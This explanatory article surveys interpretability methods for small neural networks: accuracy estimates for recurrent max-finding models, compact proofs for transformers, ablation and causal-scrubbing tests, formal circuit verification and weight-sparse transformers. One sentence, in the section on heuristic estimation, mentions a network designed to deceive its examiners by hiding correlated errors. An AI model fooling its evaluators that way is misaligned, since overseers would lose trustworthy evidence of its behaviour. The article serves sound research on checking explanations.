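For the model with 32 weights, ARC therefore used approximate symmetries. The handmade version of the ten-weight model has an exact symmetry, in which reversing the signs of both numbers swaps the roles of U and V. A reader who has checked the three cases for positive *a* therefore does not need to check the other three separately. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so its analyst has to decide whether to ignore the differences or calculate them.

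The 32-weight model is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC produced two estimates of this accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. The researchers say the estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They also say they "more-or-less" have a full understanding of the model, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller model.

They also used what they had learned to build a better model by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent. This shows that they know a good method for the task, but it is weaker evidence that they know the trained model's method, because the handmade model does not make the same mistakes.

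A patient person could probably still check this model. Checking 512 patterns at ten minutes each would take only about 85 hours, and the symmetries reduce the number of patterns. But she would have to keep track of the approximations as well as the cases, and she could easily make mistakes in two weeks of such work.

### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

For the third model, ARC gave up on going through regions and looked for features instead. After rescaling, it found five neurons that have weights close to 0, 1 or −1 and take hardly any input from the other eleven. The table shows what these five would compute as they receive the numbers 3, 1, 5 and 2 in turn, if their weights were exactly 0, 1 or −1.

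| Neuron | What it computes | After 3 | After 1 | After 5 | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the newest one | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | How far the newest number exceeds that | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the newest | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number before the newest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two before the newest | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

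Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number so far is negative. At each step, neuron 2 takes the value of their previous sum, and neuron 4 computes ReLU of the newest number minus that sum. Anyone can check the rows for these two neurons by hand. If the description holds after one step, it holds after the next, so by induction it holds for lists of any length.

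The other three neurons show how the model could find the second-largest number. After the final 2, neuron 7 is 3, because the largest number is 5. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5 and is 1, because the largest of the remaining numbers is 3. Leaving out any number other than the largest would have made no difference. A model with all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums could therefore find which number is the largest and the value of the second-largest.

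ARC built such a model by hand, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, compared with 16 in the trained model, and ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in the handmade one. Most of the trained model's other eleven neurons have dense connections, so their weights don't reduce to a few ones and zeros. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and ARC did not account for their errors, which grow as the neurons become more complex.

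A person can check the description of five neurons in an afternoon, but the description does not explain why the model is right 95.3 per cent of the time or show which lists it gets wrong. ARC therefore considers the explanation incomplete. It has asked other researchers for a method that estimates this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling, and says that success with most of its larger models would be a major research breakthrough.

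Readers of ARC's post soon made progress with some of the other neurons. One reader found a simple formula for the inputs that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden neurons. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared, and it fits the recorded values with *R*² = 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The reader could only partly derive it from the weights.

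Keane, another reader, sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases. Setting all but the two largest numbers in a list to zero raised the accuracy to 100 per cent, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the model's mistakes by interfering. Switching off almost any neuron sharply reduced the accuracy, so a few neurons are unlikely to perform most of the computation.

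Later analysis in the same discussion found that the set of active neurons stays fairly stable once a large number has arrived. With the active neurons fixed, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. Each pair of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers has its own matrix, and ten positions allow 90 such pairs. This is far fewer than 10⁴³, but the patterns came from observing the model, and a reply in the discussion pointed out that a mechanistic estimate would require deducing them from the weights. Keane was unsure whether the resulting calculation met ARC's request.

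### Networks with nothing to explain

ARC's clearest success since then is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for MLPs with random weights. The method estimates summary statistics of each layer's activations, such as averages and correlations, from those of the layer before. At the last layer, this gives an estimate of the network's average output without running any inputs through it.

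In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method had a lower error than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The researchers also proved that, for very wide networks and small enough errors, the method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions. The method's advantage was greater for rarer events, which matters for ARC's original purpose.

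Even so, such an estimate would be tedious to check by hand, because the correlations between 256 neurons alone fill a table with 65,536 entries for every layer. Random networks also have no learned structure to explain. The second-largest-number models do have learned structure, but they are recurrent, which makes them harder because the same weights act at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much more difficult than random MLPs.

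In 2026 ARC also announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, again for random MLPs. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that they did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding learned structure and using it in an estimate.

### From an estimate to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs that guarantee a model's minimum accuracy, whereas an estimate can be wrong. Each proof combines a written argument that applies to every model of the same design with a calculation that a computer runs on one model's weights. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, because the written argument is much shorter.

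Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights, and on average the models are right 99.92 per cent of the time. They all work in nearly the same way. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so 25 gets almost 500 times as much attention as 20. It then copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because only one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger than 6.

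"The model attends to the largest number and copies it" is an explanation anyone can remember. The most direct way to prove how accurate the model is doesn't use it at all, and simply runs the model on all 16.8 million lists. Proofs that do use it need far fewer operations, but they guarantee less:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Time by hand at one operation a second |
|---|---|---|---|
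| Run the model on every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 4.5 million years |
| Consider only simplified lists | 95.3% | 34 million | 13 months |
| Also consider parts of the model separately | 70.2% | 2.1 million | 24 days |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 67.5% | 4.2 million | 49 days |

The simplified lists contain at most three different numbers. For the list 12, 5, 40, 9, the simplified versions contain the largest number (40) and end with the same last number (9), and the other places are filled with copies of numbers from the list, as in 12, 12, 40, 9 or 5, 40, 5, 9. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all the simplified versions of a list, it is also right on the list itself. Roughly, this is because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 12 and 5 cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than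 the worse of the two would alone.

The shorter proofs save more operations by bounding parts of the model separately, using the worst case for each. This can be much too pessimistic. Suppose the model's margin of safety is the sum of two parts. When a certain token is present, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When it is absent, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The margin is therefore never below 9. But adding the worst value of each part gives 0 − 1 = −1, even though those two values cannot occur together.

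Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of the second part into the first. In the example, the first part is then always 10, the second varies between −1 and 1, and the guaranteed margin is 9 again. In the real models, this trick raised the guarantee from 35 to 70 per cent without noticeably increasing the number of operations.

### Measuring how much is left unexplained

Gross and colleagues also measured how much understanding of the model each proof uses. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. Running the model on every list requires no such assumptions, so it leaves about a billion values, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each list. The proof with simplified lists leaves about 16,000. Considering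 parts separately reduces this to about 8,000, and simplifying the attention scores reduces it further, to about 4,000.

Across the researchers' 102 ways of building a proof, proofs with fewer unexplained values tended to be shorter. The researchers call this relationship suggestive. One exception in the table is the proof with simplified attention scores, which has the fewest unexplained values but takes twice as many operations as the proof above it.

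These counts are also large compared with the model. Even the proofs that use everything the researchers knew leave at least half as many values as the network has weights, and some leave about as many. The sentence about attending and copying describes the method well, but an explanation that lets someone derive a guaranteed accuracy still takes thousands of numbers. A mathematician could check the written argument in the usual way, but she would need a computer for the calculation. At one mistake per thousand operations, she would make about 2,000 mistakes in the shortest proof listed above.

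More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Some proofs assume that the attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Among the 151 models, the guarantee was tighter for those that fit this assumption more closely, even though the proof was the same length. The tightness of a guarantee can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is.

### Small errors that might add up

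A proof has to allow for every way the parts it leaves out could combine, however unlikely. If a hundred errors each change a score by 1 in a random direction, they will typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't track their directions has to allow for 100.

When Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each of the matrices behind the attention scores, instead of their product, the error in each matrix was small. But the proof had to allow for the worst way those errors could combine, which was orders of magnitude worse than what actually happened, so it guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate, because the errors have no structure and the absence of structure is hard to prove.

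ARC helped fund this work and concluded that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. It compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate for someone who has found no pattern in them. ARC would likewise assume that errors are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) applies this idea to the same kind of model. Its explanation roughly follows the proof with simplified lists but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are. The comparison is not exact, because Wu estimated the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, and only for lists in which all the numbers differ. His estimate can also be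 wrong if the errors are related in a way he did not notice, as one would expect in a network that someone had designed to deceive its examiners.

### Two explanations of one network

All 151 transformers learned the same method, so a single written argument could be reused. Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method. One example is modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. A summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research, describes networks that learned this task in several ways. Some use a familiar method called the Clock, others use a less intuitive one that the researchers named the Pizza, and still others use more complicated procedures. Even a complete explanation of one network may therefore be false of another with the same design and task.

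Modular addition is a simple example of a group operation, a rule for combining two things of the same kind into a third. Another example combines two successive rearrangements of five cards into a single rearrangement. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that two teams published apparently valid explanations of the same group-operation model, but that the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other.

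Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations because they reward several virtues at once, including accuracy and simplicity. If both teams had to derive a guaranteed accuracy from the weights, an explanation based on structure the network lacks would have to allow for larger errors, so it would need a longer proof or give a weaker guarantee. But the comparison would be of little use if unstructured errors made both guarantees close to zero.

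## How can a short explanation be tested against the network?

Compact proofs test an explanation by the guarantee someone can derive from it, but the calculations are long even for a tiny transformer. Researchers more often run experiments in which they change an activation inside the network and compare the effect on the output with the explanation's prediction.

Suppose we add two neurons, S and T, to the network with neurons P, Q and R. S and T each have weight 1 on both inputs, and R has weight 1 on S and −1 on T. The inputs *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 9, so S and T both output *a* + *b*. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, P outputs 0, Q outputs 2, S and T both output 8, and R outputs 0 + 2 + 8 − 8 = 2.

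A researcher explains this network the same way as the smaller one: P and Q measure how far each input exceeds the other, and R adds the two. S and T play no part, so P and Q are the circuit that feeds R.

### What to put in place of an activation

To ablate a neuron, a researcher has to replace its activation with something. The table shows three common choices for Q when the inputs are 3 and 5.

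| Replacement for Q | Value of Q | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over all 100 pairs | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Resampled, here from the pair 1 and 7 | 6 | 6 |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because nothing in training makes it a neutral value. If a neuron output 5 on every input and R relied on that 5, zero ablation would change the result even though the neuron carries no information about the input. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the mean can be a value that never occurs. Here Q is always a whole number and its mean is 1.65. That is close enough to the correct value of 2 that Q looks almost unimportant on this input.

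*Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean its activation carries no relevant information about the current input. Resampling tests this directly, because the neuron keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection to the input. Researchers average over many draws, because 8 of the 100 pairs also give Q the value 2 and a single draw could pick one of them.

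Another option is the constant that reduces the model's performance least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) found that even random circuits scored better with this constant than with mean or resampled values, but they still scored far below circuits optimised for the task.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that affect a circuit's score, including the replacement value, the size of the components and the token positions. A reader therefore needs a short description of the method along with the score. For the toy network, this could be "S and T were resampled from random pairs for all 100 inputs, and the output did not change."

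### Keeping the circuit and removing it

A sufficiency test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. The explanation passes this test because the toy network still gives the right distance for all 100 pairs when a researcher sets S and T to zero. A necessity test ablates only the circuit. The explanation passes this test too, because setting P and Q to zero makes the output always 0, which is right only for the ten pairs in which *a* equals *b*.

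A sufficient circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, at least on the tested inputs. But its average error can be small even if it is far off on some of them. A circuit with only P would be right for 55 of the 100 pairs, and its average error over all 100 would be 1.65, but for 0 and 9 it would be wrong by 9. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore measures the largest differences between the circuit's output and the model's over a large sample of inputs.

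A necessity test shows that the behaviour depends on something in the circuit, but not that every part is needed. A circuit containing half the network would probably pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* therefore tests whether a circuit is minimal, in addition to running statistical tests of whether the circuit preserves the behaviour and whether the behaviour is localised there.

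A circuit can also be sufficient without being necessary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a model with two identical circuits whose results go into an OR operation. Removing either circuit doesn't change the result of the OR because the other is sufficient. An explanation that includes only one of them is incomplete.

The paper proposes a completeness test to detect this. A researcher removes the same group of components from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares how the two perform. If the group is the entire known circuit, the circuit has no components left but the model still works, which shows that the circuit was missing a backup. The test should cover every possible group, but a circuit of 20 components has more than a million, so researchers test a sample. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead searches for the backups. Adding them to a known circuit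 left about half as much incompleteness as adding random components.

### Copying activations between two runs

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. On the input 8 and 2, P is 6, Q is 0 and the output is 6. Copying both values into the run on 3 and 5 changes its output from 2 to 6, so P and Q carry all the information that distinguishes these two outputs. Copying only P gives 6 + 2 = 8, and copying only Q gives 0.

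A reader can follow such an experiment with just the two inputs and a list of what the researcher copied. But the experiment covers only one pair of inputs, and it shows where the information is without showing what P and Q mean.

The direction of copying also matters. Researchers can start from a run with the right answer and damage it (noising), or start from a damaged run and restore it (denoising). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains why finding a complete circuit requires both. If two branches feed an OR gate, damaging one has no effect, so noising can miss them, but restoring one is enough to bring the answer back. If they feed an AND gate, restoring one has no effect, so denoising can miss them, but damaging one is enough to lose the answer. When a component adds its inputs, as R does, either direction works.

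### Testing what each part stands for

Causal scrubbing tests claims about meaning. If P really stands for the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, a researcher should be able to replace its activation with one from any other input for which that amount is the same. For the inputs 3 and 5, the procedure is:

1. *a* exceeds *b* by 0, so the researcher picks a random pair for which this is also true, such as 4 and 9, and takes P's value from it, which is 0.
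2. *b* exceeds *a* by 2, so she picks a random pair such as 6 and 8 and takes Q's value, which is 2.
3. S and T are supposed to be irrelevant, so she takes both of their values from any random pair. The pair 7 and 6 gives 13 for each.
4. R computes 0 + 2 + 13 − 13 = 2, the same output as before.

In a deeper network, she works backwards from the output and repeats the replacements at every layer. She does this for many inputs and compares the model's average performance with and without the replacements.

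The test can reject an explanation that identifies the right circuit but misinterprets part of it. Suppose someone claims that P only signals whether *a* is larger. If that were true, then for inputs 5 and 3, changing P from 2 to 8, its value for 9 and 1, would leave the output unchanged. But the output would change from 2 to 8.

But causal scrubbing only checks which inputs are equivalent for a component. An excess and its square divide the inputs into the same groups, so the explanation that P and Q give squares and R takes their roots would also pass. The Redwood researchers acknowledge that the method cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. Vague explanations are also hard to refute, because they allow few replacements. For example, the explanation "the network outputs the distance", with no claim about individual neurons, allows hardly any.

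Software can derive the replacements from the explanation, so a reader does not have to check them one by one. She still has to read the whole explanation, including what each component represents, and judge whether it is specific enough for passing the test to be meaningful evidence.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

Unlike causal scrubbing, whose replacements should leave the output unchanged, an interchange intervention makes a replacement that should change the output in a particular way. Interchange interventions belong to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

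The researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm that computes *X*, the excess of *a* over *b*, and *Y*, the excess of *b* over *a*, and outputs *X* + *Y*. She matches *X* with P and *Y* with Q. She then runs the algorithm on 3 and 5 but sets *X* to 6, its value for 8 and 2, so the algorithm outputs 6 + 2 = 8. When she copies P's value from the network's run on 8 and 2 into its run on 3 and 5, the network also outputs 8.

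Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and network agree. This test is demanding because neither pair has a distance of 8, so an algorithm that only reproduced the network's ordinary outputs could easily get it wrong.

A different algorithm, which computes *D* = *a* − *b* and outputs its absolute value, also agrees with the network on every swap if *D* is matched with P and Q together. Researchers also have to guess which algorithms and matches to try, a limitation that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. The reader needs both the algorithm and the rule that matches its variables to activations, and should check the rule too, because a complicated one could do part of the computation.

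### How two omissions can cancel

The explanation has passed every test so far, but S and T each have a large effect on the output. Their effects cancel because R adds one and subtracts the other.

| Ablation, for inputs 3 and 5 | S | T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both set to their mean | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Both resampled from 7 and 6 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
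| Only S set to zero | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Only T set to zero | 8 | 0 | 10 |

In the row where only S is zero, the sum is −6, which ReLU turns into 0. Causal scrubbing doesn't detect the problem because it takes all the unimportant inputs to a neuron from the same random example. The completeness test doesn't detect it because it only removes parts of the proposed circuit, so S and T always stay in the model together.

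The distance output is right without S and T, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* why leaving them out is a problem for anyone who wants to combine explanations. Suppose the toy network has a second output, computed from S, that gives the sum of the inputs. The circuit for the sum is S, and the circuit for the distance is P and Q. A reader who combines these correct explanations would expect P, Q and S to produce both outputs. But without T, the distance for 3 and 5 comes out as 10 instead of 2.

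Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count components as unimportant only if researchers can remove any combination of them, fully or partly, without changing the output. If researchers can remove two components together but not separately, both count as important, so the circuit for the distance has to include S and T. This lengthens the explanation, but only by a sentence if the author says that S and T cancel each other out.

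### Random and adversarial partial ablations

Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues use two kinds of samples. One kind is a random partial ablation, in which each unimportant component keeps a random share of its contribution. If S keeps 75 per cent and T keeps 25 per cent, the output for 3 and 5 is 2 + 6 − 2 = 6. One random draw has an 88 per cent chance of changing the output by more than 0.5, so a few draws will almost certainly reveal the cancellation.

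Random draws work less well if the effect is spread over many components. Suppose 100 omitted neurons each add 0.1 to the output and another 100 each subtract 0.1. Random partial ablations typically move the output by about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel out. An adversarial ablation removes only the neurons that subtract, which raises the output by 10. To find such combinations in a real network, the researchers repeatedly adjust how much of each component they ablate, in the direction that increases the error.

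The strict requirement also rules out explanations that amount to a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output for that example and matters for no other. Keeping only the relevant component would then reproduce every training output, even though the components had nothing to do with how the network works. The explanation would fail when only some of the irrelevant components were removed, because the remaining ones would interfere with the output.

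Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a small language model with 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use, and about 205 mattered at each token position. They measured how far ablating the others changed the model's predictions, using the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
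|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The decomposition therefore holds up fairly well under a short search but fails badly under a long one, so a reader needs to know how long the search ran as well as how large an error it found. It isn't clear how much of this failure is a defect. In the example with 200 neurons, a reader might reasonably prefer the explanation that leaves them all out, since only a very unusual ablation makes them matter. Bushnaq and colleagues have no precise rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform to understand or edit the model, and on which inputs.

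### How many explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many do in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first tested every possible circuit in the network by removing everything else and running what was left. Of these, 85 had perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of the 85 as logic gates that matched the activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

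They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could implement them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This stricter causal test left fewer candidates, but still far more than one.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The counts of circuit readings are too low because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of candidates, but only up to about four gates.

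Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits.

The toy network shows one way several readings can arise. If its inputs are only 0 and 1, the distance between them is XOR. P is on when only *a* is 1, and Q is on when only *b* is 1. R might then be an OR gate or another XOR gate, because the two differ only when P and Q are both on, which never happens on these inputs. An interchange intervention can decide between them. Copying P's value from the run where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 into the run where *a* is 0 and *b* is 1 turns both neurons on. R then outputs 2, which makes it an OR gate if any positive output counts as on.

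The count of 85 circuits probably exaggerates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal, so some may be the same circuit with a few harmless extra parts. They also removed all the other parts at once, without trying partial ablations. The networks were tiny and the tasks simple, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

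### Does it matter which explanation is right?

Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs on inputs like those tested can use any explanation that passes the test. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position and recommend that researchers state what an explanation is for. They mention a dispute over an intervention method. Critics objected that an intervention can activate pathways the network does not normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the network's mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanation still allowed people to predict and control the model.

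The choice between the two readings matters once someone changes the network or gives it unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an engineer edits the toy network so that P is always on. If R is an OR gate, the output will always be 1. If R is an XOR gate, the output will depend on Q. Both readings were right about every input before the edit, but only one predicts the outputs afterwards. Someone who only wants the outputs for ordinary inputs could run the network instead, so an explanation is often most useful where the readings disagree.

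Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest that an explanation should either account for all of the network's internal states or include a causal justification for leaving some out. Under that requirement, the toy explanation would at least have to mention S and T.

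Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose further criteria from the philosophy of science. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small change gives a better balance of accuracy and simplicity. The version in which P and Q give squares and R takes roots fails this test, because deleting the squares and roots makes it simpler and no less accurate. An explanation is "fruitful" if it also predicts observations that nobody had made when it was written, such as what R does when P and Q are both on. Fruitfulness is more useful to a checker, because she can choose the new experiment herself and does not need to agree with the author about what counts as simple.

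### Circuits with proven guarantees

The tests above use samples, so a circuit might fail on an input between two tested ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a method for proving that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a continuous range of inputs. The method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gives both the same input, and uses a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. If the proof succeeds, the difference stays below a chosen tolerance for every input within a small distance of the given examples.

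They compared this with the usual search, which removes parts as long as the circuit agrees with the network on sampled inputs. The proven circuits always agreed with the network throughout the range, and the table shows how often the sampled circuits did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled and proven | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
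| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, so the guarantee gives the reader little more to examine, but finding them took minutes instead of less than a second. The networks were small image classifiers, and current verification programs can't handle the largest models.

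Hadad and colleagues also prove that a circuit keeps working when the omitted parts take any combination of values that some input in a given range could produce. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation had this property only 33 to 63 per cent of the time. Even this guarantee would not reveal the cancellation in the toy network, because S and T are equal on any single input.

A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any group of its parts would break it. The circuit made of P, Q, S and T is not subset-minimal, because S and T cancel and can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues also prove that a simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because adding S to P and Q breaks the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues would call the four-neuron circuit the faithful one, so the smallest working circuit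 isn't always the one a checker should want.

A circuit can also depend on the examples that researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search method many times on random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if the search nearly always selects it, exclude it if the search nearly always rejects it, and otherwise make no decision. They then prove, with a stated level of confidence, that their decisions to keep or exclude components would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples:

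*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

Here *p* is the probability of leaving out each example, and *τ* is the share of runs that must agree. With *p* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.95, the guarantee covers any five changes.

This guarantee covers only the stability of the search, so a method that selected the same wrong neurons whatever the examples were would receive a perfect certificate. Anani and colleagues therefore measured separately how well their circuits preserved the models' behaviour, and found that the certified circuits were usually smaller and more accurate than uncertified ones. A proof may cover a circuit's agreement with the network, its stability or its size, but no such proof establishes what the circuit's neurons mean. A reader who sees the word "certified" still has to find out which property was proved and on which inputs.

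## Can a circuit small enough to draw on a page explain what a language model does?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the best-known circuit in a trained language model. The circuit explains how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that John occurs twice, others use this at the end of the sentence to steer attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

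The diagram fits on a page, but each head contains about 200,000 weights, so the 26 boxes stand for some five million weights that the diagram does not explain. The circuit also had gaps, some of which were apparent in the original tests. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* later found ordinary sentences of this type on which the circuit and the model gave very different outputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* adds that what a circuit has to explain depends on the choice of ablation. The researchers had replaced activations with averages over similar sentences. These averages preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit explains which name the model picks but not why it outputs a name at all.

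### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, hardly any weight is exactly zero. The residual stream is a list of numbers, called channels, and each neuron can read from and write to all of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI to have very few connections. In the sparsest ones, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can use only a few channels, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

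Training begins with a dense model. After every step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. A milder rule allows only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. The models learn from Python code, and most have eight layers.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that still performs well, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training text. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

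The parts of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A reader who has checked every edge therefore has no more weights to check inside the nodes.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the tasks.

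Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Spreading the same number of nonzero weights over a wider model improved its predictions and also shrank its circuits. The researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

### Closing a string

Python programmers can put text in double or single quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. After `print("hello` the next token should be `")`, and after `print('hello` it should be `')`. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this task with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

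1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote (the detector). Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one (the type neuron).
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type neuron as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive result favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

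For example, suppose the detector is 1 on the opening quote and 0 on three other tokens, and the query is 5. The quote's match score is 5 × 1 = 5, and the other tokens score 0. The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the quote receives *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 3), or 98 per cent, of the attention.

| | Double quote | Single quote |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on the opening token | 1 | 1 |
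| Type neuron on the opening token | 1 | −1 |
| Attention to the opening token | 98% | 98% |
| Output of the head | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Predicted ending | `")` | `')` |

With a hundred other tokens, the quote would receive only 60 per cent of the attention, but the output would keep its sign because the type neuron is zero at every other token. The mechanism should therefore also work for longer strings.

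To compare the diagram with the network, a checker looks up nine weights and confirms, for example, that the two kinds of quote push the type neuron in opposite directions. She also has to accept that the diagram treats the query as constant, although it is only approximately so. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant across all their Python text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. The constant therefore accounts for about four fifths of what the query contributes.

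### The other 32 connections

The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, the channel that matches queries with keys, and the value channel. Together they have 41 edges, of which this task uses 9. The other 32 connect them to parts of the model that do nothing for this task but may matter in other code. The diagram therefore explains only what the four components do when a string needs closing.

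Gao and colleagues think 41 edges are few enough that someone could have found the circuit without starting from a task. They also found that in ordinary training text, one of the channels the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this channel as a good example and say others are less clean.

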